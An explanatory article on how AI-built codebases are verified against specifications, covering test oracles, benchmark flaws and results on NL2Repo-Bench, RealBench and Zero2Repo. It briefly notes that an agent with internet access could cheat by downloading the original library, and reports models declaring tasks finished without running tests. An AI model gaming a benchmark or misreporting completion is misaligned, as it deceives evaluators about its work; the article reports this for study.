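# Verifying whole codebases that AI builds from written specifications

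## What it means for a generated codebase to be correct

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a file editor and a browser. An agent can now take a written description of a piece of software, called a specification, and build a whole repository, which contains the project's source code, configuration, build instructions and tests. Each separately checkable statement in the specification is a requirement. Verifying the repository means finding out whether the software does what the specification requires. Researchers do this to compare models, and people who commission software from an agent do it to decide whether they can rely on the result.

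The need grows as people write less of the code themselves. In *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe developers moving from writing code to defining tasks, supervising the work and reviewing the results. They add that agents' code often contains logical defects, performance problems and security holes that are hard to catch with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code.

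### The oracle problem

A program is functionally correct when, for every input its specification covers, it does something the specification allows. Functional correctness depends only on behaviour, so two programs that share no code can both be correct, and a tidy, well-commented program can be wrong.

Nobody can try every input, so testers run the program on some inputs and compare each result with the right answer. Finding the right answer is often the hard part. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses "test oracle" for any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and "oracle problem" for the difficulty of obtaining one. Researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically when the paper appeared, but generated inputs are of little use to a tester who does not know what the program should do with them.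 When no specification or other program supplies the answer, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester needs a source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by this source, which they define as what one would point to in defending the verdict. It can be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, an earlier version of the same program, the current code and its tests, a person's own criteria, or a language model's general knowledge. A crash is easy to judge because it is wrong under almost any specification. Barr and colleagues class it as an "implicit" oracle.

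Each authority has a weakness. Tests that record what existing code does will catch later changes, but they also pass any bug the code already contains. A second program is good evidence only to the extent that it is independent, so one program by an unrelated team is better evidence than five versions from one model that agree. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one, and in just over half, the verdict was not based on any specification. They rank the authorities by conceptual argument and did not measure error rates. They also concede that a well-tested reference program can be a better guide than a defective specification.

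There may be no single standard of correctness for a codebase. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that each system has one true oracle, arguing that software engineering is partly social and that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. This problem is common when software is built from a prose specification, since two people can read the same sentence and expect different programs.

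### An invented example: the expense tracker

Suppose a user asks an agent for a small command-line program, written in Python, that keeps track of expenses. The program and its faults are invented. The specification has six requirements:

1. `add` records an expense with a date, an amount and a category.
2. Recorded expenses are still there after the user closes the program and opens it again.
3. `list` shows the expenses between a start date and an end date.
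4. `total` prints the sum of the expenses in a given month, such as March 2026.
5. `export` writes all expenses to a file that a spreadsheet program can open.
6. The program uses only Python's standard library, so that it runs on machines where nobody can install extra packages.

The agent delivers three files. `store.py` saves and loads expenses, `report.py` filters them and adds them up, and `cli.py` reads the user's commands and calls the other two.

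If `cli.py` tries to load `storage.py` but the agent named the file `store.py`, the program stops on its first line. This is an execution failure, which means the project does not install, build, start or finish, so nobody can test its behaviour. Running the project can't show whether the code behind the six requirements is excellent or missing.

Once the program starts, other faults become visible. If there is no `export` command, a feature is missing. If `list` accepts two dates but ignores the end date, the feature is half-built, and a user who always lists expenses up to today will never notice. If `total` compares only the month number, its logic is wrong, because it adds the expenses of March 2025 to those of March 2026. And if `report.py` relies on pandas, a data-analysis package, the agent has ignored a constraint. The program then prints the right figures on the developer's machine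 but fails on the machines that requirement 6 exists for.

One more fault sits in no single file. `store.py` saves an expense of 12.50 as 1250 cents, a sensible choice. `report.py` reads the stored number as whole euros, which is also sensible if nobody has decided otherwise. A tester who checks `store.py` alone finds that 1250 goes in and 1250 comes back, and a tester who checks `report.py` alone finds that it adds correctly. Only someone who runs `add` and then `total` sees a lunch that cost 1,250 euros. (How often agents produce each kind of fault is an empirical matter, and the benchmark E2EDevBench supplies measurements.)

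Suppose the tracker has a test suite with one test per requirement. The test for requirement 4 records 12.50 and 7.50 in March 2026 and 30.00 in April 2026, then checks that the March total is 20.00. The version of `total` that ignores the year prints 20.00, and all six tests pass even though requirement 4 is broken. No test contains expenses from the same month of two different years, so the suite lacks an input on which the correct and faulty programs behave differently. Coverage, the share of code lines that a test suite runs, would not reveal the gap either, because the test runs every line of the faulty function. Testers can search for such gaps with mutation testing, in which they plant deliberate faults in a correct program and count how many the suite detects.

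### Tests that are too weak and tests that are too strict

Barr and colleagues define the two possible errors by imagining a ground truth that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The test for requirement 4 is unsound because it accepts a wrong program. A test that required the exact output "Total: 20.00 EUR" would be incomplete, because the specification doesn't fix the wording, and a tracker that prints "20.00" would meet requirement 4 but fail the test.

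Both errors turned up in the benchmarks that researchers have used since 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the model the name and arguments of one function and a short description of what it should do. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, 7.7 of them on average. Earlier work had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this was a poor guide to correctness, because right and wrong solutions got largely similar scores on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each.

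Fewer than eight tests per problem leave a lot unchecked. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a system named EvalPlus to measure how much. They had ChatGPT write around 30 inputs for each problem, altered these mechanically to get about a thousand more, and compared each model's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average to 764 tests per problem. Almost every result for the 26 models dropped, with GPT-4's score falling from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it.

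Liu and colleagues exposed a faulty ChatGPT solution that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The code sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a data type that does not preserve order, but the order still came out right on HumanEval's original test inputs. They also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, which serve as the oracle, affecting 11% of the problems. One reference solution rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had caught.

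*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved evaluation from single functions to real repositories. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each pairing a bug report or feature request with the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The model receives the report or request and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code. The edit counts as correct if it passes all the developers' tests for that problem. These include at least one test that failed before the original change and passed after it, and a median of 51 others that check whether the edit broke anything else. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

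The developers had written those tests to check their own change, not someone else's. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers filter the problems and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It then audited 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description never mentioned. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a valid solution that organises the code differently fails before any test runs. The auditors chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. Even so, the audit found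 about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of these have over-strict tests or incomplete prompts, but others have tests that check too little. Human reviewers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while an agent-assisted review put it at 4.1%. The top models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If that pass rate and the 30% estimate are both roughly right, the models passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. They may have done so because of weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated details, or answers seen in training.

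Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, tried to measure both errors directly by having a language model judge solutions to 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and comparing those judgments with the test results. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These rates are weaker evidence than OpenAI's reviews by engineers, because Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault and the language model can also misjudge solutions, but they support the same conclusion.

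A patch can pass all the developers' tests and still be incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) documents such patches. Of those that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had project maintainers review passing patches and reported that many would not be merged. Maintainers apply a broader standard than functional correctness, since they can reject working code for its style.

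### Why a whole repository is harder to check

HumanEval fixes the name and arguments of every function, and in SWE-bench most of the names already exist in the repository. An agent that starts with an empty folder chooses all the names itself. One agent might compute monthly totals in a function named `month_total`, another in a class named `Ledger`, and a third might do it inside a larger piece of code. Tests that call code by name can therefore fail a correct program because the agent didn't guess the name they use, as in the `get_annotation` case.

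Evaluators therefore add an interface contract, which fixes the names, commands, arguments and return types through which tests reach the software. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) gives the agent such a contract alongside the description of the required behaviour and leaves the architecture and algorithms open. For requirement 4 of the expense tracker, the contract need only specify that the command `total 2026-03` prints a number with two decimals and nothing else. A test for the exact text "20.00" is then fair. However, the contract gives the agent part of the design, so the evaluation no longer measures whether the agent would have designed a usable interface itself.

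Installation and configuration add more ways to fail. A HumanEval function needs little beyond a Python interpreter, but a repository may need particular versions of a dozen packages, a configuration file and a running database. When it fails to start in the evaluator's environment, the fault can be in the code or in the environment. One defect OpenAI lists in the original SWE-bench is that some tests could fail merely because of the operating system or the Python version.

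Stored data makes the same command give different answers at different times. If one test leaves an expense of 30.00 behind, the next test's total is off by 30.00, and a correct tracker fails. Barr and colleagues count database contents and configuration settings among a test's inputs, and treat resetting to a known starting state as a step of the test. When Chen and colleagues assembled training problems for Codex, they removed the ones whose results changed from run to run. An evaluator of whole projects cannot do the same, because requirement 2 is that the tracker keeps data between runs.

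Requirements also affect one another. Six requirements make 15 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The confusion between cents and euros arises when `add` and `total` are used together, so a suite that tests each file in isolation will miss it however many tests it has. Most suites cover only a small part of the combinations, so testers have to guess which ones are likely to go wrong.

### Counting passes

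Evaluators summarise test results in two main ways. The test pass rate is the share of a generated project's tests that it passes. The full-pass rate is the share of projects that pass all their tests. A tracker that passes 19 of 20 tests has a test pass rate of 95% but counts as a failure in the full-pass rate.

The test pass rate gives credit for partial work, but it counts tests, whereas a user would count requirements. A tracker with no `export` command can score 95% if one of the 20 tests concerns `export`, but only 50% if ten do. The full-pass rate avoids this weighting, but it gives a codebase that fails one test the same score as an empty folder. Results for APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, were originally reported with both rates. Chen and colleagues used only the full-pass rate on APPS, noting that the test pass rate had served to reduce statistical noise when hardly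 any solutions were fully correct.

For large projects, the average share of checks passed can be far higher than the share of projects that pass every check. If a project has to pass *n* independent checks and passes each with probability *p*, it passes all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With 400 checks, that is about 30% if *p* is 99.7% and under 2% if *p* is 99%. To pass all 400 checks nine times in ten, the agent would have to fail each check with a probability of no more than about 1 in 3,800.

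A similar decay appeared in an early experiment. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They remarked that a human programmer who can chain two operations can chain any number.

The formula is only a guide because real failures cluster. Suppose 1,000 projects with 400 tests each have an overall test pass rate of 99.7%, or 1,200 failed tests. If the failures are independent, about 700 projects have at least one and about 300 pass in full. But a missing function name can stop a whole test file from loading. If the failures come in blocks of 40, one block per affected project, only 30 projects are affected and 97% pass in full. Clustering can also lower the full-pass rate. If every project fails the same over-strict test, the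 test pass rate falls by only a quarter of a percentage point but the full-pass rate drops to zero, so the full-pass rate is reliable only if every test is sound.

### The first systems that built whole projects

In 2023 researchers began to build systems that produced complete programs from a short request. Two well-known systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, divided the work among several copies of a language model with roles such as architect, programmer and tester. Neither team had a ready-made oracle to decide whether a complete program was correct. MetaGPT's developers used HumanEval for single functions and rated whole projects on a four-point scale, from software that didn't run at all to software that ran flawlessly. ChatDev's developers combined three automatic measures: whether the code was free of unfinished placeholders, whether it ran, and how similar it was to the request, based on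 numerical vectors that a model produced from each.

These measures catch execution failures and visibly unfinished features, but they are much weaker at catching logic errors. The expense tracker that combines March expenses from different years would do well on all three of ChatDev's measures, because it runs, has no placeholders and contains the right vocabulary about dates and totals. Similarity to the request has the same defect that Chen and colleagues had found in textual overlap with a reference solution. A careful human rater might catch the error, but only if they thought to enter expenses from two years.

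DevBench, published in 2024, brought more executable checks to the problem. Yang and colleagues report that it uses 22 selected repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript and C or C++, splits development into stages, and scores each stage separately with executable checks and a language model as judge. Separate scores help locate an agent's weaknesses. But the agent begins each stage from materials supplied for that stage, so it could score well on every stage and still be unable to carry its own design through to a working program.

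## Rebuilding Python libraries and running their original tests (NL2Repo-Bench)

Evaluators can get an oracle for a whole project from existing software. Many open-source libraries pass a test suite that their maintainers wrote, and the same tests can check a version that an agent rebuilds from a description. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) does this with 104 Python libraries. For each one, the agent receives a single document and an empty folder, and works without help until it stops. DevBench supplied fresh materials at every stage, but here the agent must build on its own earlier decisions.

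### From a library to a task

Ding and colleagues searched GitHub for libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines, to exclude trivial projects and systems too large for current agents to keep track of. Each library needed at least 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and some activity in the past three years. It also had to include tests for pytest, a common Python testing tool, and pass them all. An annotator installed each candidate and ran its tests. If any failed, the annotator looked for a cause in the environment, such as the wrong Python version, and dropped the library if the failures persisted.

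None of these criteria concerns how much of a library's code its tests run. A full pass is therefore strong evidence that a rebuilt library is correct if the tests run nearly every line, but weak evidence if the test suite is thin.

The annotators then wrote a specification from the code. A scanner listed every class, function and constant in the source files, with its signature (name, arguments and return type) and file location. The annotators described each entry's purpose, inputs, outputs and behaviour. They could draft text with a language model but had to check every detail against the source. The finished document also includes a general description of the project, the packages it needs, its directory layout and examples of how to use important functions. It averages about 18,800 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

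The specifications in NL2Repo-Bench are far more detailed than what a customer would write. The expense tracker's specification says that `total` prints the sum of a month's expenses. One in the style of NL2Repo-Bench would add that `report.py` contains a function `month_total`, which takes a year and a month as whole numbers and returns an amount in cents.

Python experts compared each document with the code, and a second scan confirmed that no class or function was missing. Ding and colleagues then had agents attempt the tasks, and a senior engineer reviewed the failing tests to decide whether the document, the environment or the agent was at fault. The team repaired the faulty documents and environments. These trials find gaps that affected the agents used, and a different agent may be affected by others. The original library passes the tests, which proves that they can be passed but not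 that the document contains enough information to pass them.

### How a submission is run

The agent starts in a folder that holds only the document. It receives one instruction and can work for any number of rounds. When it stops, the evaluators copy its files into a Docker image, a packaged operating environment in which the original library passed all its tests, and run those tests there. The agent's score on each task is the percentage of tests that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over all 104 tasks.

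Before running any tests, pytest loads every test file, and a file that imports a missing name fails to load. By default, pytest then stops without running a single test, so one wrong name could reduce a whole library's score to zero. Ding and colleagues changed this so that the remaining tests still run. If a name is missing, the agent now loses only the tests in the files that import it, which may still be dozens.

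The evaluators also relaxed packaging rules. Some libraries won't build without a README or licence file, so the team removed such checks or added placeholder files. The image already contains the packages that the original library depends on, so an agent that forgets to declare one can pass every test and still deliver a library that fails on its first import when a user installs it on a clean machine. The tests can still reveal other packaging faults. For example, if the agent leaves out `__init__.py`, the file that conventionally marks a folder as a Python package, imports can fail, along with the tests that depend on them.

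### The first results

No agent passed more than 40.2% of the tests on average, and none rebuilt more than five of the 104 libraries in full. The table shows selected results from Ding and colleagues. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, unless the table lists another harness. The percentages are average test pass rates, first by the size of the original library and then over all 104.

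| Model | Up to 1,500 lines | 1,500 to 4,000 lines | Over 4,000 lines | All 104 libraries | Libraries passed in full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 51.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 40.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1% | 41.3% | 16.1% | 37.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Cursor) | 44.9% | 40.9% | 16.8% | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 27.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 22.7% | 3 |
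| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 25.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 13.8% | 1 |

The two ways of counting rank the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average but completed only three libraries, as many as Kimi K2, whose average was little more than half as high. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower average than Sonnet 4.5 but completed five. A difference of two libraries in a single run may be chance. Even so, the averages were almost no help in predicting how often a model would produce a working library.

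GPT-5 scored low, at 21.7%, because it often set up part of a project and then waited for a user to confirm that it should go on, though no user was there. Ding and colleagues found this by reading its sessions. In 84.5% of tasks, it never used the command that declares the work finished. It averaged 78 rounds per task, against 182 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score is a fair measure of GPT-5 working alone in this harness, but a poor guide to the code it would have written if a user had told it to continue.

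Qwen3-Thinking had a different problem, declaring 49.0% of the tasks finished within 100 rounds. Ding and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model's reasoning leads it to conclude that its code is right, so it skips the tests that would reveal errors. Claude Sonnet 4 never declared a task finished within 100 rounds, and it left only 1.9% of tasks without a declaration.

Many of the projects that did reach the tests failed on import errors. The agent had written sensible code but arranged the files wrongly, or one module tried to import something that another didn't provide. Others failed because a function's signature or a class's attributes didn't match those the tests used. Ding and colleagues don't say how many failures fell into each group, so we can't tell from their analysis whether faulty logic or faulty assembly caused more failures.

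Ding and colleagues also compared the order in which agents used their tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to edit a file, run tests it had written itself and edit again. Weaker models often made several edits in a row without running anything, or moved from folder to folder looking for files they had already created. More rounds would not have helped much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose as its cap went from 50 to 200 rounds and then barely changed.

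The paper gives the Claude models' large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a main reason for their lead. That is plausible for tasks that run to hundreds of rounds, but the paper compares models that also differ in size, training and persistence, so it can't isolate the effect of the window.

### Newer scores from model developers

When *NL2Repo-Bench* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, its abstract still gave 40% as the best average score. By then, developers were reporting much higher scores. The highest in their documents is 69.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in the *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The card gives 58.0% for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It lists no score for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although it compares both with GLM-5.3 on other benchmarks.

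DeepSeek's models improved fastest. NVIDIA's developer page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* gives scores of 39.4% for the preview of V4-Flash and 54.2% for the 31 July version. In August, DeepSeek's change log, *更新日志* (2026), listed a score of 61.5% for the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports 68.2% for a later Flash model, V4.1-Flash-1017.

GLM-5.3 scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2, which scored 48.9%. According to Z.ai, the two have the same base model, so the whole gain came from post-training, the later phase in which developers train a model for particular kinds of work. Post-training can make a model better at programming, and it can also train the model to keep going, run its tests and not wait for an absent user. The first results suggest that these habits alone would be worth many points.

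Small differences between these scores mean little, because Z.ai and DeepSeek each ran their own evaluations, and DeepSeek used its own harness, which it has since published. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026) points out that an agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness. Ding and colleagues found only a one-point spread when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three harnesses, but Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in loops so often in OpenHands that they moved it to another harness. Claude Opus 4.8's score is 69.7% on both Z.ai's and NVIDIA's pages, which suggests that the pages repeat one measurement rather than report two independent ones.

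The original libraries are public, so an agent with internet access could also cheat by downloading one to get a perfect score. Ding and colleagues placed no additional constraints on the environment, and the tools they list include one that fetches the contents of a web address. Z.ai uses fixed rules and a language model to prevent unauthorised downloads in its runs. These safeguards would not help against contamination, where the model reproduces the library from its training data.

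The developers' pages also don't list how many libraries passed all their tests. An average of 69.7% over 104 tasks could mean anywhere from 0 to 72 did, depending on how the failures are spread across the libraries.

### A test that rejects a correct library

The original tests have one great advantage over tests that evaluators write for the purpose: the maintainers wrote them to protect a library that people use. The drawback, already familiar from SWE-bench, is that the maintainers had their own code in front of them. Suppose the expense tracker is a published library with a class named `Ledger`, and its test suite contains this test:

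```python
from tracker.store import Ledger

def test_add():
    ledger = Ledger()
    ledger.add("2026-03-02", "12.50", "lunch")
    assert ledger.rows == [("2026-03-02", 1250, "lunch")]
```

The last line checks that the ledger keeps its expenses in a list named `rows`, with each amount in cents. An agent might give `Ledger` the right methods, `add` and `total`, but store the expenses in a small database using Python's standard library. Every command would give the right answer, and the test would still fail because this `Ledger` has no `rows`. If 10 of the library's 40 tests check `rows`, a tracker with no faults would score 75%.

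Evaluators can fix this by changing the document or the test. If the document describes `rows`, the test becomes fair, but the agent no longer chooses how to store the data. If the test instead adds two expenses and checks the total, the list and the database both pass. Zero2Repo rewrote its hidden tests in this way so that they don't depend on one implementation. NL2Repo-Bench keeps the original tests and relies on the document to make them fair.

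That demands a lot of the annotators. The scanner lists classes, functions and constants, but `rows` is an attribute set when the program creates a ledger, so an annotator has to notice that a test reads it. Ding and colleagues include class attributes among the typical mismatches, which they explain by saying that agents miss subtle constraints. Some of these mismatches may instead come from gaps in the documents.

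One NL2Repo-Bench experiment gives a rough idea of how much such gaps could matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, was given the complete test suite along with the document. Its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries it passed in full rose from 3 to 18. An agent that can see the tests can find any name or attribute that the document omits. It can also run the tests and fix what fails, which would help even with a perfect document, so over-strict tests probably account for only part of the 19-point gain. Most of the failures have some other cause, since 86 of the 104 libraries remained incomplete even when the agent could see every test.

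Annotators had to keep strictly to what the code does, so any bug that the original tests accept can also end up in the document. NL2Repo-Bench therefore measures how closely an agent reproduces a library, which is the same as correctness only where the library is correct.

### How much of the design the agent receives

Commit0, a 2024 benchmark by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, gives agents much of a library's design. They start with its file structure and function signatures and must fill in the code to produce the complete library.

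Ding and colleagues contrast their benchmark with this, saying it has "no scaffolding or signatures". The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because their instructions to annotators require each document to describe every function with its arguments and return values. Each document must also include the complete directory layout, apart from the tests, so that the agent can recreate it. The agent therefore receives much the same skeleton as in Commit0, but as text instead of code, and has to create the files itself. It makes few architectural decisions, so poor architecture can't be the main reason for the low scores, though the paper partly blames it. The scores are better evidence that agents in 2025 struggled to implement a detailed design across many files.

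In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) supply the design as diagrams. They argue that programmers in companies usually work from a design already derived from the customer's wishes. Each of their 61 tasks combines a description of a Python repository with two diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for software designs. The package diagram shows which modules exist, what each offers the others and which modules import which. The class diagram shows the attributes and methods of every class, including arguments and return types, and how the classes are connected.

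The tests are also new. Experienced programmers wrote about 50 for each repository, and RealBench reports that together these tests run 79.76% of the code's lines. The tests still call classes and methods by name, and the class diagram supplies those names.

Even when given the design, the best of six models passed only 19.39% of the tests on average. The models usually created the modules that the diagrams called for, but the code in them contained syntax and logic errors. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the design and concluded that detailed diagrams matter a great deal.

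RealBench's lower score doesn't show that it is harder than NL2Repo-Bench, because the models worked differently in the two evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both and reached 37.0% on NL2Repo-Bench, where many of the libraries are larger. For NL2Repo-Bench, Ding and colleagues ran it as an agent that could execute its code and repair it for hundreds of rounds. For RealBench, Li and colleagues had models generate the repository all at once, module by module, or with retrieved material. This difference may well matter more than any difference in the specifications.

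The results for repository size are more informative because they compare tasks within one benchmark. On RealBench, test pass rates fell from over 40% for repositories of under 500 lines to under 15% for those of more than 2,000. NL2Repo-Bench scores also fall as repositories grow, for every model in the table above. Having more tests can by itself lower the full-pass rate but not the average test pass rate, so these declines mean that individual tests are less likely to pass in larger repositories.

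Stricter testing is an unlikely explanation on RealBench, since the tests run about 91% of the lines in the smallest repositories but only 74% in those of 1,000 to 2,000 lines. The structure of the code is a better explanation. In the smallest group, about 71% of the functions don't rely on other code in the repository. In the largest group, only 26% do not, and the code is spread over 23 files on average instead of three, so one faulty function can break many others and make their tests fail. The models did best when they wrote repositories under 1,000 lines in one go and built larger ones module by module.

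## Hidden acceptance tests that must all pass (Zero2Repo)

NL2Repo-Bench gives partial credit, so an agent can earn a high score without finishing a single library. Zero2Repo gives credit only when a project passes every test. Yang and colleagues released it in October 2026 with 17 tasks, nine in Python and the rest in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. The tasks include building a URL parser, a one-time-password generator and a navigation filter. Each program already exists as an open-source project, as in NL2Repo-Bench, but language models wrote new specifications and rewrote the tests for Zero2Repo.

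### How a project gets its score

The agent starts with two documents and an empty folder. The product requirements document describes what each feature must do, including in boundary cases and failures. The interface contract lists everything the tests call, including error types. The agent designs the rest.

The AI has two hours, during which it can write and run its own tests, but it never sees the hidden tests or learns how it would do on them. It can't reach code-hosting sites or install the original project through the package manager, and a scan rejects submissions that import that project.

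To submit, the agent writes a file containing a fixed line of text. If the agent ends its session without writing this file, it scores 0 and the hidden tests never run. After a valid submission, the evaluators copy the agent's folder into a fresh container (an isolated copy of the starting environment), cut off the network, add the hidden tests and run them without first installing or building the project. The software can't depend on packages that the agent installed outside its folder, because the new container doesn't have them. It can still depend on undeclared packages that came with the environment, a gap that NL2Repo-Bench also has.

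The project scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. No language model takes part in the verdict.

### One requirement, from sentence to test

One task is to build a Python library that reads TOML, a format for configuration files. One requirement is that callers can supply their own converter for floating-point numbers. Python normally stores these numbers in binary, which can't represent 0.1 exactly. Its `Decimal` type can, so someone writing a program that handles prices may want the library to produce `Decimal` values instead.

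The requirements document gives the example `precision-matters = 0.982492`. With a `Decimal` converter, the result must equal the decimal number written in the file, "not a binary float of that magnitude". Whole numbers must not go through the converter.

The interface contract turns this into a function that the tests can call, `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. Here `s` is the TOML text and `parse_float` is the converter, which receives each floating-point number as it is spelled in the file. A test of the kind that Yang and colleagues describe would look like this:

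```python
from decimal import Decimal
import tomlparse

result = tomlparse.loads("a = 1\nb = 0.1", parse_float=Decimal)
assert result["b"] == Decimal("0.1")
assert type(result["a"]) is int
```

The test uses 0.1, which binary cannot represent exactly, so it catches a faulty library that might first turn the text into a binary number and then pass that to `Decimal`. The result would be 0.10000000000000000555 followed by more digits, which the test rejects. The faulty library would pass if the test used 0.5, which binary can represent exactly. The last line checks the type because Python treats `Decimal(1)` and `1` as equal, so comparing values would not detect that a whole number had gone through the converter.

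The requirement also covers converters that wrongly return a dictionary or a list. The library must then raise a `ValueError`, but not the subclass of `ValueError` that it uses for invalid TOML, so a test that accepted any `ValueError` would not catch a library that raised the wrong one. An agent could not work out this rule from the TOML format. One version of the README for Tomli, the original library, describes the result as undefined, while another specifies a `ValueError`. The test is fair only because the requirements document states the expected behaviour.

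### Testing the tests

The rewritten tests use only the interface in the contract, so they don't rely on private attributes like `rows` in the expense tracker. They also compute their expected values without calling the agent's code. For example, one task is to build a library that signs messages with a secret key, using the standard HMAC calculation. Zero2Repo's test calculates the HMAC separately and compares it with the library's result, because a test that used the library both to sign a message and to verify the signature would pass even if the library made the same mistake in both steps.

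Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues check that its tests accept correct code and reject faulty code. A reference implementation, adapted from the original project to the new names, must pass every test. They then use a form of mutation testing, in which they inject defects into a working implementation, replace it with an empty shell or add a prohibited shortcut. The tests must reject every one of these versions. For the TOML converter, the requirements document lists suitable defects, such as ignoring the converter or applying it to whole numbers.

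These checks found that one test suite accepted a program that broke an explicit ban on input and output, and that another could not detect violations of a rule about status codes. Validation continued until a round found no defects, and 10 of the first 11 tasks needed more than one round.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 suggest how much a test suite can miss before such checks. The first usable test suites in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) missed 271 of 1,307 injected defects, or 20.7%. One missed defect involved a list of visitors allowed to use a service. If the list contained only ranges of network addresses, the program treated it as empty and admitted everyone. The tests used only lists that mixed ranges with other entries. Adding a test with a ranges-only list and a visitor outside those ranges exposed the fault.

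*LoLBench* (2026) used language models to alter correct solutions so that each violated one section of the specification but still passed the tests for existing behaviour. The original projects' tests for the new features caught 61% of these altered solutions. The benchmark's expanded test suite, which increased the number of tests from 1,480 to 2,234, caught 96%.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many defects they injected. They release a task only when its tests reject every injected defect, so the mutation score on those defects is always 100%. Defects that nobody had used to improve the tests would give a better estimate of what the tests miss.

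### Near misses and missing results

Yang and colleagues tested 18 pairs of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each pair attempted each of the 17 tasks once, and 134 of the 306 runs passed every test. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's harness, solved 15 tasks. It passed 505 of 507 tests on one of the other two tasks and 308 of 320 on the navigation filter, which no pair solved.

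The table sorts each pair's 17 runs by outcome, for a selection of pairs and for all 18 together.

| Model (harness) | Passed all tests | Passed 90% or more, but not all | Passed under 90% | No complete test result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (OpenCode) | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenCode) | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
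| GPT-6 Sol (Codex) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (OpenCode) | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenCode) | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (OpenCode) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (OpenCode) | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (OpenCode) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Step 5 Preview (OpenCode) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| All 18 pairs | 134 | 95 | 26 | 51 |

Of the 172 unsuccessful runs, 121 ended in a submission that failed at least one test. Most of these submissions almost succeeded, with 95 passing at least 90% of their tests and 23 passing at least 99%.

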